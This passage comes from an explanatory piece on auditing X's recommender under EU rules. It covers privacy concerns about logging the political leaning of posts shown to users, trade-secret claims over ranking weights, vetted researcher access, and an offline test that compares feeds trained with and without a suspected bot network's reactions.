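Privacy is a further concern, since a record of what someone saw can reveal their politics. The September 2025 code could log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts X showed each user, along with their ID, though the logging was off by default. Such records would help researchers study how feeds affect opinions. But Bekavac and Mayer warn that labelling people's posts by political leaning comes close to processing political data that EU privacy law specially protects.

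Companies also treat ranking weights and experiments as trade secrets. X has published its weights, which somewhat weakens the case for secrecy, though a competitor would probably gain more from the trained network or the data behind it than from the weights.

Vetted access partly addresses all of these concerns, because it lets researchers study sensitive material under formal controls without making it public. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders can't judge whether security or trade secrecy justifies an omission if they can't see what the company left out.

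Some useful tests would not require a company to hand over sensitive data. For example, a platform could train two copies of its recommender, one with a suspected bot network's reactions and one without, and report how much the resulting feeds differ. It could do this offline, without changing anyone's feed. Article 40(3), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lets regulators demand an explanation of how a platform tests its recommender. The Commission could ask whether a company has run this test and, if so, what it found.
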